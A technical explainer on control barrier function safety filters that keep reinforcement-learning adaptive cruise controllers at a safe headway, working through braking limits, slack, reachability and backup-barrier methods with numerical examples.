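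The controller must also be locally Lipschitz, which means that, near any given state, a change in the state changes the command by at most a proportional amount. This rules out sudden jumps and ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution. According to *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the filtered command is locally Lipschitz if the original controller, α and the gradient of h all are. Neural networks with the usual activation functions are locally Lipschitz because each of their layers is. A command with random exploration noise is not, because the same state can produce different commands. Even with this noise, the direct calculation for the headway barrier remains valid as long as the car's speed and gap change continuously and the limit holds at all times.

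Ames and colleagues prove a partial converse in their 2019 overview. If some controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded set, and the gradient condition holds, then h is a CBF on that set. So replacing Nagumo's boundary condition with one that applies throughout the interior doesn't exclude any such set that a controller could keep safe.

### The filter as an optimisation problem

A safety filter should change the network's command only when it has to, and by as little as possible. Writing a_RL for the acceleration that the network proposes, the filter solves

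minimise (a − a_RL)² subject to τa ≤ v_l − v_f + γh

This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Computers solve small QPs quickly. Ames and colleagues cite robots and scale-model cars that ran such controllers 200 to 1,000 times a second.

With one command and one constraint, the solution needs no solver at all. If the proposal is within the limit, leaving it unchanged gives a cost of zero, which is the lowest possible. If the proposal is above the limit, the cost rises the further a moves away from it, so the best permitted value is the limit itself. The filter therefore takes the smaller of two numbers:

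a = min(a_RL, (v_l − v_f + γh)/τ)

Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, derive this rule with the sign reversed for an object approaching a wall. Positive acceleration moves the object away from danger, so the filter takes the larger of the desired and safe commands.

If the network in the running example outputs +1 m/s², perhaps because its reward favours the set speed, the car instead brakes at 2.2 m/s² with γ = 1 or 3.9 m/s² with γ = 0.5. An output of −5 m/s² passes unchanged in both cases because the filter sets only an upper limit on acceleration, so it cannot stop the network from braking too hard or for no reason.

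Wang and colleagues give a formula that applies the same principle to several commands at once, for the case in which the commands have no limits of their own. It measures how far the proposal breaks the constraint, then corrects the proposal in the direction that raises h fastest. For the proposal of +1 m/s² with γ = 1, the left-hand side of dh/dt + γh ≥ 0 is −10 − 1.8 + 6 = −5.8 m/s. Each m/s² of braking adds 1.8 m/s, so the correction is 5.8/1.8 = 3.2 m/s², which changes the command from +1 to −2.2 m/s². If the car could also steer, and the barrier function included its sideways position, the same calculation would divide the correction between the pedals and the steering wheel.

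Adding a braking limit to the quadratic program can leave it with no solution, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*.

### What γ trades off

A small γ makes the filter intervene early and gently, and a large γ makes it intervene late and firmly. For example, suppose the ego vehicle approaches from far away at 30 m/s, the lead vehicle holds a constant 20 m/s, and the network always proposes to hold the current speed. The filter starts correcting the command when the limit falls to zero, at h = 10/γ, and from then on the car follows the limit exactly. The last two columns of the table describe this approach, and the second column gives the limit in the running example.

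| γ (per second) | Limit on a at a 60 m gap | Gap at which correction begins | Hardest braking during the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.9 m/s² | 74 m | 1.9 m/s² |
| 1 | −2.2 m/s² | 64 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 5 | +11.1 m/s² | 56 m | 4.2 m/s² |

As γ grows, the hardest braking approaches 5.6 m/s² and the correction begins only at the edge of the safe set. The filter then behaves much like a switching filter, which leaves the network's commands unchanged until the last moment. Wang and colleagues point out that switching filters interfere least in principle but can make a vehicle move erratically if the network keeps driving it back to the edge.

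With γ = 0.5, the filter requires braking at 3.9 m/s² in the running example but never more than 1.9 m/s² during the approach, because a car with this filter would already have slowed down before the gap shrank to 60 m. It can be in the example state only if something unusual happened, such as another vehicle cutting in or the filter switching on late. A small γ is therefore comfortable in steady traffic but can cause sharp braking after a cut-in, even though the car is still inside the safe set.

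A lower γ makes the filter override the network more often as the car approaches the minimum headway, but it does not change that minimum. Once the two speeds match, the limit is γh/τ, which is zero or positive throughout the safe set, so the network may follow at a headway of exactly 1.8 s.

Outside the safe set, the effect of γ reverses, and a larger value requires harder braking. Ames and colleagues define α for negative values of h as well, so that a car that has left the set has to return. This is useful because noise or an inaccurate model can push a real car slightly out of the set. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s cuts in 50 m ahead, which leaves h at −4 m. The acceleration limit is then −6.7 m/s² with γ = 0.5 and −7.8 m/s² with γ = 1. The shortfall shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt), so a larger γ also means a quicker recovery.

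A curved α can behave quite differently from a straight line. In 2014, Ames and colleagues used the function B = −ln(h/(1 + h)), which grows without limit as h approaches zero, and required dB/dt ≤ γ/B. In terms of h, this means

dh/dt ≥ −γ(h + h²) / ln((1 + h)/h)

With γ = 1, the value they used, this constraint lets h fall at up to 272 m/s when the margin is 6 m, so it has no practical effect on the running example. At a margin of 1 m, it allows only 2.9 m/s. For a car closing at 10 m/s, the constraint takes effect about 1.7 m from the boundary. This helps explain why the simulated car, closing at about that speed, exceeded the 0.3 g comfort limit when it braked under this constraint alone. Functions such as B, known as reciprocal barriers, are undefined outside the safe set, so Ames and colleagues generally prefer h.

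### A fixed minimum gap

A headway requirement becomes very weak at low speed. At 1 m/s, a headway of 1.8 s is a gap of only 1.8 m, and at a standstill the required gap is zero. A designer can subtract a standstill distance from h, which leaves the derivative unchanged. It might seem simpler to drop the speed term altogether and require a fixed minimum gap z₀:

h = D − z₀

The derivative of h is v_l − v_f, which doesn't contain the commanded acceleration a. The CBF condition becomes v_l − v_f ≥ −γh, and at any moment either every command satisfies it or none does, so a filter based on it can't correct an unsafe command. Braking changes the car's acceleration at once, but the rate at which the gap closes changes only as the car slows.

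Differentiating again gives a_l − a, where a_l is the lead vehicle's acceleration. The relative degree of h is the number of times it must be differentiated before the command appears. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) uses this fixed-gap version of ACC, which has a relative degree of two, as its main example. The headway barrier has a relative degree of one because it already contains the ego speed.

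The usual remedy is to build a second barrier function from the first and apply the CBF condition to that. With straight-line rates k₁ and k₂, the second function is

ψ = dh/dt + k₁h

and the filter enforces dψ/dt + k₂ψ ≥ 0. Written out, this is

d²h/dt² + (k₁ + k₂) dh/dt + k₁k₂h ≥ 0

Control engineers call this an exponential CBF. For the fixed gap it gives the limit

a ≤ a_l + (k₁ + k₂)(v_l − v_f) + k₁k₂(D − z₀)

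In the running example, with z₀ = 10 m and both rates at 0.5 per second, the limit is a_l − 10 + 12.5 = a_l + 2.5 m/s². If the lead vehicle holds its speed, the network's proposal of +1 m/s² passes. If the lead vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the limit drops to −1.5 m/s² and the filter replaces the proposal.

Unlike the headway barrier's constraint, this one includes the lead vehicle's acceleration, a_l, which radar does not measure directly. Xiao and Belta assume that the lead vehicle travels at constant speed, so a_l is zero. A designer who can't assume that has to estimate a_l or substitute the hardest braking the lead vehicle might apply. With a worst case of 6 m/s², the limit in the example is −3.5 m/s², even when the lead vehicle isn't braking.

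A high-order CBF generalises the construction by replacing k₁h and k₂ψ with functions that may be curved, and by repeating the step as often as the relative degree requires. Xiao and Belta compare straight lines with squares for a minimum gap of 10 m, and find that the results depend heavily on the choice. In their final simulations, the closing speed in metres per second may be at most h for the straight line and 0.02h² for the square, with h in metres. Both allow 50 m/s when the gap is 50 m above the minimum. The square is stricter at smaller gaps and more permissive at larger ones. At 10 m above the minimum, for example, it allows only 2 m/s, while the straight line allows 10 m/s.

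### The smaller set that the guarantee covers

An exponential or high-order CBF does not protect every state with h ≥ 0. Its guarantee covers only states in which ψ ≥ 0 as well. For the fixed gap and straight-line rates, that second condition is

v_f − v_l ≤ k₁(D − z₀)

The closing speed must not exceed k₁ times the spare gap. With z₀ = 0, this means the time to collision must be at least 1/k₁ seconds. With k₁ = 0.5 and z₀ = 10 m, a car closing at 10 m/s must have a gap of at least 30 m when the filter takes over.

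Moon and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. In their simulation, an object should stay at least 3 m from the origin, and there is a wall at 1 m. The object starts at a safe 5 m but is moving towards the wall at 25 m/s. The first rate is 4.5 per second, so ψ starts at −25 + 4.5 × 2 = −16. The object hits the wall even though the simulation puts no limit on its acceleration. The filter satisfies its constraint throughout, but the theorem doesn't cover this starting state because ψ is negative. The equivalent for ACC is a vehicle that cuts in at an acceptable distance but travels much more slowly than the ego vehicle.

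To fix this, they rescale h so that it equals −1 at the wall, then replace h in the last term of the exponential condition with h/(h + 1). The required push away from the wall then grows without limit as the object approaches it. In their simulations, this prevents the collisions but requires extremely high accelerations.

### Working in time steps

A neural network issues commands at intervals, every 0.1 s in several of the studies above, so designers often use a version of the condition for discrete steps:

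h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now), with 0 < η ≤ 1

*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this form for robots moving among obstacles. In each step, h may lose at most a fraction η of its value, and a smaller η keeps the system further from the boundary. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the proof as a one-line recursion. After k steps, h is at least (1 − η)^k times its starting value, so h never becomes negative.

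Wang and colleagues show how the two versions correspond. A continuous rate γ lets h shrink to e^(−γΔt) of its value over a time step Δt, so the matching value is η = 1 − e^(−γΔt). With γ = 1 and steps of 0.1 s, η is about 0.095.

In the running example, h must then be at least 0.905 × 6 = 5.43 m after one step. If neither vehicle changes speed, the gap shrinks by 1 m and h falls from 6 m to 5 m. Each m/s² of braking adds 0.185 m to h, nearly all of it because the lower speed reduces the required gap, and the rest because the car travels slightly less far. The limit is therefore (5 − 5.43)/0.185 = −2.3 m/s², close to the continuous value of −2.2. The lead vehicle can brake during the step, so its acceleration now slightly affects even the headway barrier. If it braked at 6 m/s², the gap would shrink by another 3 cm and the limit would fall by about 0.16 m/s².

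In discrete time, the problem of relative degree remains in practice, because a command changes the gap too little within a single step to be useful. For the fixed gap, each m/s² of braking adds 5 mm in 0.1 s. A car closing at 10 m/s with 1 m to spare would have to brake at about 181 m/s², more than 18 times the acceleration of gravity, to meet the condition with η = 0.095. A designer has to look further ahead or include speed in the barrier function. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) combines the condition with model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead.

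For the simple two-vehicle model, the discrete condition is still linear in a, so the filter remains a minimum of two numbers. Wang and colleagues warn that for most other systems the condition turns the QP into a harder, nonconvex problem, for which a solver can return a solution that is not the best one. The condition also applies only when the computer checks it, so behavior between samples needs separate treatment.

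### Why the proof ignores the network's weights

The proof requires that the car starts in the safe set, that the model describes how the gap and speeds change, and that every command that reaches the car obeys the limit. The resulting bound, h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), does not include the network's proposal a_RL. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) requires the filter to replace any command that breaks the barrier constraint with one that satisfies it. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) describes the QP as a filter for any reference signal, whatever its source.

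The filter corrects even an untrained network that always proposes +2 m/s². Behind a lead vehicle travelling at a constant 20 m/s, the filter overrides every command once the limit has fallen below 2 m/s². The car slows to 20 m/s and its gap settles towards 36 m, exactly 1.8 s of headway. A well-trained network might save fuel, brake more smoothly and leave a longer gap, but the filter guarantees the same minimum headway for both.

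Retraining the network therefore does not affect the proof, but changes to the car can invalidate it. A heavier load or worn brakes change how the car responds to a command, and a biased radar changes the value of h that the filter calculates.

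## What if the brakes cannot deliver what the constraint demands?

The proof that a filtered car keeps its headway assumes that the car can brake as hard as the filter asks. At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the headway barrier asks for a deceleration of (v_f − v_l)/τ. A car with braking limit b can comply only if

v_f − v_l ≤ τb

With τ = 1.8 s and b = 5 m/s² (firm braking, but well short of an emergency stop on a dry road), the closing speed can be at most 9 m/s.

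An ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, 54 m behind a stopped car, has a headway of exactly 1.8 s, so h is zero and the state counts as safe. The constraint then requires braking at 16.7 m/s², more than three times the 5 m/s² the brakes can deliver. Even at full braking, the vehicle needs 90 m to stop, so it hits the stopped car at √(30² − 2 × 5 × 54) ≈ 19 m/s. With these brakes, D − τv_f is not a control barrier function, because the definition requires a command within the brake limits that satisfies the constraint in every safe state.

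The rate γ determines whether the filter reacts early enough to avoid such states. Suppose the car approaches the stopped vehicle from far away and the network always proposes to hold 30 m/s. With γ = 1 per second, the filter first corrects the command at a gap of 84 m, which is 6 m too late to avoid a collision. With γ = 0.5 per second, it starts at 114 m. The braking it requires still exceeds 5 m/s² about a second later, but if the car brakes fully from then on, it stops with 12 m to spare. A designer who tested only γ = 0.5 would see no collision and might conclude that the barrier was sound.

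### The gap that braking needs

A better condition starts from the two stopping distances. If the lead vehicle brakes at its own limit b_l, it stops after v_l²/(2b_l). The ego vehicle, braking at b from the same moment, stops after v_f²/(2b). The ego vehicle may use up the gap plus the lead vehicle's stopping distance, so it stays clear if

D ≥ v_f²/(2b) − v_l²/(2b_l)

In the running example, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a vehicle at 20 m/s. If their maximum braking rates are b = 5 m/s² and b_l = 8 m/s², they need 90 m and 25 m to stop, so the ego vehicle needs a gap of 90 − 25 = 65 m to avoid a collision if the lead driver makes an emergency stop. With a gap of 60 m, it hits the lead vehicle at about 7 m/s even if it brakes fully from the first instant. The state is therefore not recoverable, even though its 2 s headway satisfies the 1.8 s barrier.

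The formula compares only the final positions, so it is valid when the ego vehicle takes at least as long to stop as the lead vehicle (v_f/b ≥ v_l/b_l). Otherwise the vehicles may be closest while both are still moving. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at only 3 m/s², again at 30 and 20 m/s. The formula gives a required gap of −10 m, as if no gap were needed. But the car is faster at first, so it needs a gap of (v_f − v_l)²/(2(b − b_l)) = 10 m to avoid hitting the lorry before their speeds match. The formula also assumes that the ego vehicle reacts immediately. At 30 m/s, every tenth of a second of delay adds 3 m to the required gap.

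Where the formula is valid, it gives a barrier function that respects the braking limit:

h = D − v_f²/(2b) + v_l²/(2b_l)

In the worst case, when the lead vehicle brakes at b_l, its speed cancels out of the derivative and dh/dt = −v_f(1 + a/b). Full braking (a = −b) makes this zero, so h stops falling. Substituting into the CBF condition gives the acceleration limit

a ≤ b(γh/v_f − 1)

As long as h is zero or more, this limit never requires braking harder than b. If the gap in the running example were 80 m, h would be 15 m, and with γ = 1 the ego vehicle would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. The limit assumes the lead vehicle is always making an emergency stop, so it slows the ego vehicle even when the lead vehicle is holding its speed.

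### Keeping the headway during an emergency stop

Keeping 1.8 s of headway throughout the stop is a stronger goal than avoiding contact. Ames, Xu and colleagues derive two barrier functions for it in *Supplemental material for “Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs”*, which accompanies the journal paper in which Ames and colleagues also limited the wheel force.

Both functions have the form h = D − Δ, where Δ is the gap the ego vehicle needs. In the first function, which the supplement calls optimal, Δ is calculated as if both vehicles brake fully from now on. At each moment t, the starting gap must cover the distance by which the gap has shrunk so far plus the headway distance the ego vehicle still needs at its reduced speed, τ(v_f − bt). Δ is the largest value this sum reaches during the stop. Its closed form has many cases, depending on which vehicle is faster, which brakes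 harder and which stops first.

The second function keeps the headway term at its starting value, τv_f, instead of letting it shrink as the car slows. This reduces the formula to four cases but makes the required gaps much larger. The table shows the gap each condition requires at an ego speed of 30 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², b_l = 8 m/s² and τ = 1.8 s.

| Lead speed | Headway only | Stopping distance | Optimal barrier | Conservative barrier |
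|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 54 m | 34 m | 54 m | 88 m |
| 20 m/s | 54 m | 65 m | 73 m | 119 m |
| 0 m/s | 54 m | 90 m | 98 m | 144 m |

When the two speeds are equal, the optimal barrier requires no more distance than the ordinary headway rule, while the conservative one requires 88 m, almost 3 s of headway. A driver would probably find that intolerable, because other cars would keep moving into the gap.

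The supplement proves in detail that the conservative function is valid under the braking limit. When the ego vehicle is the faster one and also takes longer to stop, full braking gives

dh/dt = τb + v_l(1 + a_l/b_l)

The lead vehicle's acceleration a_l is never below −b_l, so the last term is never negative and h rises at a rate of at least τb, or 9 m/s here. The calculations for the other three cases are similar. Ames and colleagues leave out air drag, which only adds to the braking, and assume that the ego vehicle reacts without delay.

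### When the quadratic program has no solution

Many filters use a barrier function that nobody has checked against the braking limit. The software then needs a plan for when the QP has no solution.

The simplest plan is to brake fully. With one constraint and one command, this comes as close as possible to satisfying the headway barrier, because harder braking always raises the barrier's derivative. But infeasibility is a poor guide to whether the car can still stop. In the approach with γ = 0.5, full braking prevented the collision. With γ = 1, a car that braked fully at the filter's first intervention would still hit the obstacle at almost 8 m/s. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, criticise an earlier filter for connected cars because its emergency stop carries no guarantee.

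Another plan is to let the constraint change while the car drives. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2021), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, start from the exponential CBF for a fixed minimum gap z₀. With the lead vehicle at constant speed and both rates equal to p, its limit becomes

a ≤ 2p(v_l − v_f) + p²(D − z₀)

A designer who knows the braking limit can choose a p small enough that the filter never requires harder braking than the car can deliver. On a wet or icy road, that p may not be small enough. Xiao and colleagues therefore turn p into a variable and have the QP solve for its rate of change, ν, together with the acceleration. In their two-rate version, where only the first rate varies, this adds (D − z₀)ν to the right-hand side. The solver can then loosen the limit by raising p quickly. The minimum gap stays the same, and a higher p only lets the car approach it faster. Near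 the minimum gap, though, D − z₀ is almost zero, so the extra term has almost no effect.

In one simulation, a car started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a vehicle travelling at 13.9 m/s, with a set speed of 24 m/s and a minimum gap of 10 m. With fixed rates and a braking limit of 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), the program became infeasible once the barrier constraint took effect. The adaptive version remained feasible at lower limits, down to 0.23 g. It also worked when the limit fell from 0.37 g to 0.2 g during the manoeuvre, as it might if the tyres slipped. At a constant 0.23 g, the car had to brake fully almost all the way to the minimum gap, and at any lower constant limit it broke the safety constraint.

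That threshold follows from the braking distance. With the starting rates, the constraint first affects the car about 24 m above the minimum gap, and losing 10.1 m/s of closing speed at 0.23 g takes about 23 m. Once an adaptive barrier takes effect, it can use all the available braking, but it cannot recover the distance the car has already closed. The feasibility theorem of Xiao and colleagues likewise requires the constraint to become active while the original problem still has a safe solution.

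They also tried subtracting an adjustable margin from the gap. For ACC, they recommend a margin at least as long as the minimum braking distance. This version takes less computation than the one with adjustable rates but starts braking earlier. Both versions kept the minimum gap when they added random errors of up to 4 m/s to the speed and 0.9 m/s² to the acceleration.

### What slack does to the guarantee

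The third plan keeps the program solvable by allowing it to break the barrier constraint at a price. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, add a slack variable ε ≥ 0 to the discrete-time condition:

h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now) − ε

The program pays a penalty for each unit of ε, with a weight such as 10¹², so it uses slack only when the actuator limits leave no alternative. Adding ε/η to both sides gives

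h(next) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)(h(now) + ε/η)

This is the original condition for a new function, h + ε/η. If the slack never exceeds ε, the new function stays at or above zero, and therefore

h ≥ −ε/η

With ε = 0.5 m and η = 0.1, the guaranteed gap is 5 m shorter. At 30 m/s, the car may come within 49 m instead of 54 m, a headway of about 1.6 s. At 2 m/s, the required gap is only 3.6 m, so a 5 m shortfall permits a collision. The enlarged set includes such collisions for all speeds below 2.8 m/s.

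Cheng and colleagues require the slack to stay within its maximum throughout the enlarged set, including the states outside the original one. In the earlier example of a stopped car 54 m ahead, with steps of 0.1 s and braking at 5 m/s², h falls by about 2.1 m in the first step, so the program needs 2.1 m of slack. If that were the maximum throughout the enlarged set, the lemma would guarantee h ≥ −21 m, which would still leave 33 m at 30 m/s. But once h is negative, the constraint also requires it to recover partially. With h at −10 m and the speed still 30 m/s, the program would need 3.1 m of slack, so the lemma doesn't apply, and the car crashes.

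At the edge of the enlarged set, where h = −ε/η, the condition reduces to h(next) ≥ h(now). The brakes must be able to stop h from falling any further. Slack thus moves the question of whether the car can recover to a different boundary without answering it. (The lemma also holds only with a chosen probability, because Cheng and colleagues estimate part of the vehicle's dynamics from data.)

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

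A designer can calculate the recoverable states directly instead of choosing a formula and then checking it against the brakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this for a linear model of ACC, using a backward recursion to compute the filter's safe set.

The recursion begins with X₀, the states that already break the safety rule. X₁ adds every state from which, for every permitted command, some permitted lead-vehicle acceleration puts the car in X₀ at the next step. X₂ adds the states from which the car cannot be sure of avoiding X₁ at the next step, and so on, so X_k contains every state from which the car cannot be sure of avoiding a violation within k steps. The sets can only grow, and the safe set contains every state outside all of them.

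In their ACC problem, the ego vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², a limit chosen for comfort, and the lead vehicle at up to 1.5 m/s². Each step lasts 0.5 s. The headway must stay between 1 and 2 s, and is calculated using 5 m/s whenever the ego vehicle is slower than that. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s, 20.5 m behind a vehicle at 14 m/s. Its headway is just above 1 s, so the state is outside X₀. If both vehicles brake as hard as the model allows, the gap after one step is 17.7 m, but the ego vehicle, now at 18.5 m/s, needs 18.5 m for a 1 s headway, so the state belongs to X₁.

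The filter then looks for the command closest to the network's proposal that keeps the next state in the safe set for every permitted lead-vehicle acceleration. Li and colleagues state that, for the complete safe set, such a command always exists and leads to a state where another one exists. The headway barrier lacks this property, called recursive feasibility, when the brakes are limited. The safe set is also as large as possible for the model, because the lead vehicle can force a violation from any state outside it.

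The computer calculates the sets in advance as collections of polytopes, regions with flat sides. The safe region can be nonconvex, so the filter has to solve a mixed-integer quadratic program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Solving it took about 30 ms on average in MATLAB on a desktop computer, well within the 0.5 s step. A training episode took about 130 s on average, longer than without the filter.

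The team trained a Q-learning agent to follow a lead vehicle at a headway of 1.5 s. The agent used a neural network to estimate the long-term reward of each command. The lead vehicle replayed 30-second pieces of FTP75, a standard city driving cycle. Without the filter, the agent broke the headway limits often early in training and occasionally later. With the filter, it never broke them in training or in the later test. The filtered agent also learned faster. The training curves cover 20 repetitions.

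Much of the high initial violation rate came from following too far behind, so the early violations are less alarming than they sound. Before training, the policy aimed for a headway of 2.5 s, which counts as a violation here only because it exceeds the upper limit of 2 s. The experiment shows that the filter enforces the limits it is given, but it does not compare collision rates.

### What ten steps and a gentle lead vehicle leave open

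The theory requires the recursion to continue indefinitely or until the sets stop growing, but Li and colleagues stopped after ten steps (five seconds). From a state outside X₁₀, the car can avoid a violation for ten steps, but possibly not for eleven. The filter can therefore move the car into a state where no permitted command satisfies its constraint. If one more round of the recursion added nothing, no later round would either, and ten steps would be enough. The paper does not report this check.

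In this model the error seems to be small. If an ego vehicle at 30 m/s is 56.5 m behind a vehicle at 18 m/s and both brake as hard as permitted, the headway stays above 1 s for ten steps and drops below it at the eleventh. The full recursion would require an initial gap of 57 m, only half a metre more. At closing speeds up to about 11 m/s, ten steps cover the period in which the headway margin shrinks.

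The bound on the lead vehicle's braking matters far more. Li and colleagues took this bound, 1.5 m/s², from FTP75, the same cycle that supplied the lead vehicle's movements in training, so the experiment could not show that the bound was too mild. Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, which the filter permits. If the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 25 m. The ego vehicle, braking at 3 m/s², needs 67 m to stop but has only 45 m, so it crashes at about 11 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² would have prevented the collision. A production system would therefore need a stronger emergency limit in addition to the comfort limit, and a safe set calculated for realistic emergency stops.

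### Judging each command by the stop that could follow

Xu and colleagues' filter achieves recursive feasibility without calculating a safe set in advance. They designed it for groups of connected cars that learn to drive together at roundabouts and intersections. Each car's neural network proposes a speed and a steering angle.

They explain that the usual discrete-time condition can fail because it looks only one step ahead and permits the same fractional loss of margin at any speed. At 50 km/h, the speed limit in their simulations, a car covers 1.4 m in a 0.1 s step. If the margin may shrink by 10% per step, the condition doesn't restrict a car approaching a stationary one until the margin has fallen to about 14 m. The car then needs about 16 m to stop, even at the full 6 m/s² of braking in their model.

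Their remedy is to ask what would happen if every vehicle braked fully to a standstill along its route, starting now. The smallest margin during that imagined stop is the backup value B. The filter permits a command only if

B(next) ≥ (1 − λ) B(now), with 0 < λ ≤ 1

Full braking always meets this condition, because if every vehicle starts the imagined stop, the next prediction is the rest of the current one, and its smallest margin cannot be lower. As long as B starts at zero or more, the filter always has at least one permitted command. When one car follows another on a straight road, B is essentially the stopping-distance barrier, calculated by simulation instead of a formula.

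When there are many vehicles, each one broadcasts its state and route once per step and calculates its own command. To keep two cars from using the same free space, the filter divides the permitted loss of margin between them and gives the larger share to the car approaching the other. A small quadratic program computes a candidate correction, and an exact check then tests it. If the check still fails after up to three repairs, the car brakes fully.

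Xu and colleagues tested the filter on ten deliberately unsafe policies, each on its own map and on an unfamiliar one. They ran each filter in the table 60 times in simulation, for one minute per run. A run lost the guarantee if the imagined stop would have broken a safety margin at any point.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps | Computing time per step |
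|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | – |
| One-step condition, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 8.0 ms |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 15.8 ms |
| Backup barrier with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 15.5 ms |
| Full braking whenever a command fails the check | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 12.3 ms |
| New filter, one program for all cars | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 80.6 ms |
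| New filter, one program per car | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 12.6 ms |

All the collisions with one-step filters followed a step in which the QP had no solution, and these filters needed slack in 18 to 59% of steps. Even with simplified vehicle shapes, the new filter avoided every collision, while the one-step condition with exact shapes did not. The difference therefore comes from the look-ahead rather than the more accurate geometry. More vehicles also reached their exits with the new filter (1.20 per second) than without any filter (0.87 per second), because collisions no longer interrupted their trips.

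The backup value was also useful as a training signal. Without a filter, policies trained with a penalty based on the backup value collided 0.05 times per km on the map they were trained on, compared with 0.71 for policies trained with a penalty based on the one-step condition. The backup-value policies still collided 0.59 times per km on an unfamiliar map, so better training did not remove the need for a filter.

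In a final test, the team replaced all 1,264 drivers in recordings from a German roundabout with filtered policies. There were no collisions over 115 km, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 s. The policies drove more aggressively than the human drivers, with smaller gaps and about four times the jerk. They were more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating vehicle if it was at least 1.4 s away, compared with 3.9 s for the human drivers, and they sometimes made it brake. By the rule of three, 115 km without a collision rules out only rates above about one per 38 km, so the case for safety depends on the theorem. The theorem assumes an exact vehicle model, communication without delay and cooperation from every vehicle, and it guarantees safety only at the sampling instants. A human driver or a cyclist would break the cooperation assumption.

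### Learning which states are recoverable

For a vehicle that can skid, the recoverable set has no simple formula. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes it by working backwards in continuous time, much as Li and colleagues do in discrete steps. The usual solvers divide the state space into a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the three variables of a simple ACC model need a million points, and six variables need a trillion.

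Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, avoid the grid by training a network on recordings of real vehicles in extreme manoeuvres. The network estimates whether a car can stay clear of obstacles for a limited period without spinning or sliding. Their learning algorithm then limits an expected cost derived from this estimate. They report more successful avoidance manoeuvres and larger safety margins than with the methods they compared, both in simulation and with a real car on slippery surfaces. But no filter corrects the trained policy while it drives, so the reachability estimate guides the policy without imposing a hard constraint. The method therefore has the general weakness of expected-cost limits, and errors in the estimate can also distort the training.

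In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) use a learned barrier function in a safety filter. They label a state as safe only if at least one simulated emergency manoeuvre within the actuator limits avoids a collision, then train the barrier function on these labels. The filter treats the actuator limits as fixed and allows slack in the barrier constraint, so its quadratic program always has a solution. In simulated racing with the parameters of a small-scale car, a conventional planner was unsafe on 12 of 200 new layouts at 4 m/s, and the filtered planner on none. A hand-derived barrier based on a simpler vehicle model was unsafe in 29 to 35% of episodes. These results are a strong reason to include the vehicle's real limits in the barrier. They do not prove that the filter is safe, because slack can weaken the guarantee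 and the labels come from a learned model of the car.

### Conservatism and computing cost

The reported computing times come from different machines and different problems, so they do not give a ranking.

| Method | Calculation while driving | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive barrier (Xiao and colleagues) | quadratic program | under 10 ms |
| Backward recursion (Li and colleagues) | mixed-integer quadratic program | about 30 ms |
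| Imagined full stop (Xu and colleagues) | predictions, quadratic program, exact check | 12.6 ms |
| Learned barrier (Vamsi and colleagues) | three networks, quadratic program | under 10 ms |

All of these are fast enough for a car that updates its command every 0.1 s. They differ more in how much preparation they need and how their computing time grows with traffic. The backward recursion's sets must be calculated before the drive, and again if the braking limit changes. The imagined stop needs no such preparation. On the roundabout, the version with one program per car took 8 ms on average with 50 vehicles, while the version with a single program for all cars exceeded the 100 ms step with 20 or more vehicles.

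The stopping-distance barrier is based on only one escape manoeuvre, braking to a stop. It therefore excludes states from which a car could swerve to safety but not stop in time, which a full reachability calculation would include. For ACC this exclusion doesn't matter, because the system controls only speed, and full braking is the best defence against the vehicle ahead. The barrier gives the same protection as the full calculation with a few multiplications, provided that the designer uses the right formula for each case.

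The required gap depends heavily on how hard the designer expects the lead vehicle to brake. In the running example, with b = 5 m/s², avoiding contact requires a gap of 14 m if the lead vehicle never brakes harder than 1.5 m/s², 50 m if it can brake at 5 m/s² and 65 m if it can brake at 8 m/s². The 60 m gap is therefore generous, adequate or too short, depending on a braking rate that the ego vehicle cannot measure before the lead driver brakes.

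## What does the agent learn when a filter corrects its actions?

A safety filter protects the car while its neural network is still learning, but it also affects what the network learns. When the filter replaces a command, the agent receives the reward for the replacement. For example, if the network outputs a command to accelerate behind a lorry and the filter makes the car brake, the reward is for braking. Whether the network learns to output safe commands itself depends on how the training program handles the corrections.

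### A truck trained behind a filter

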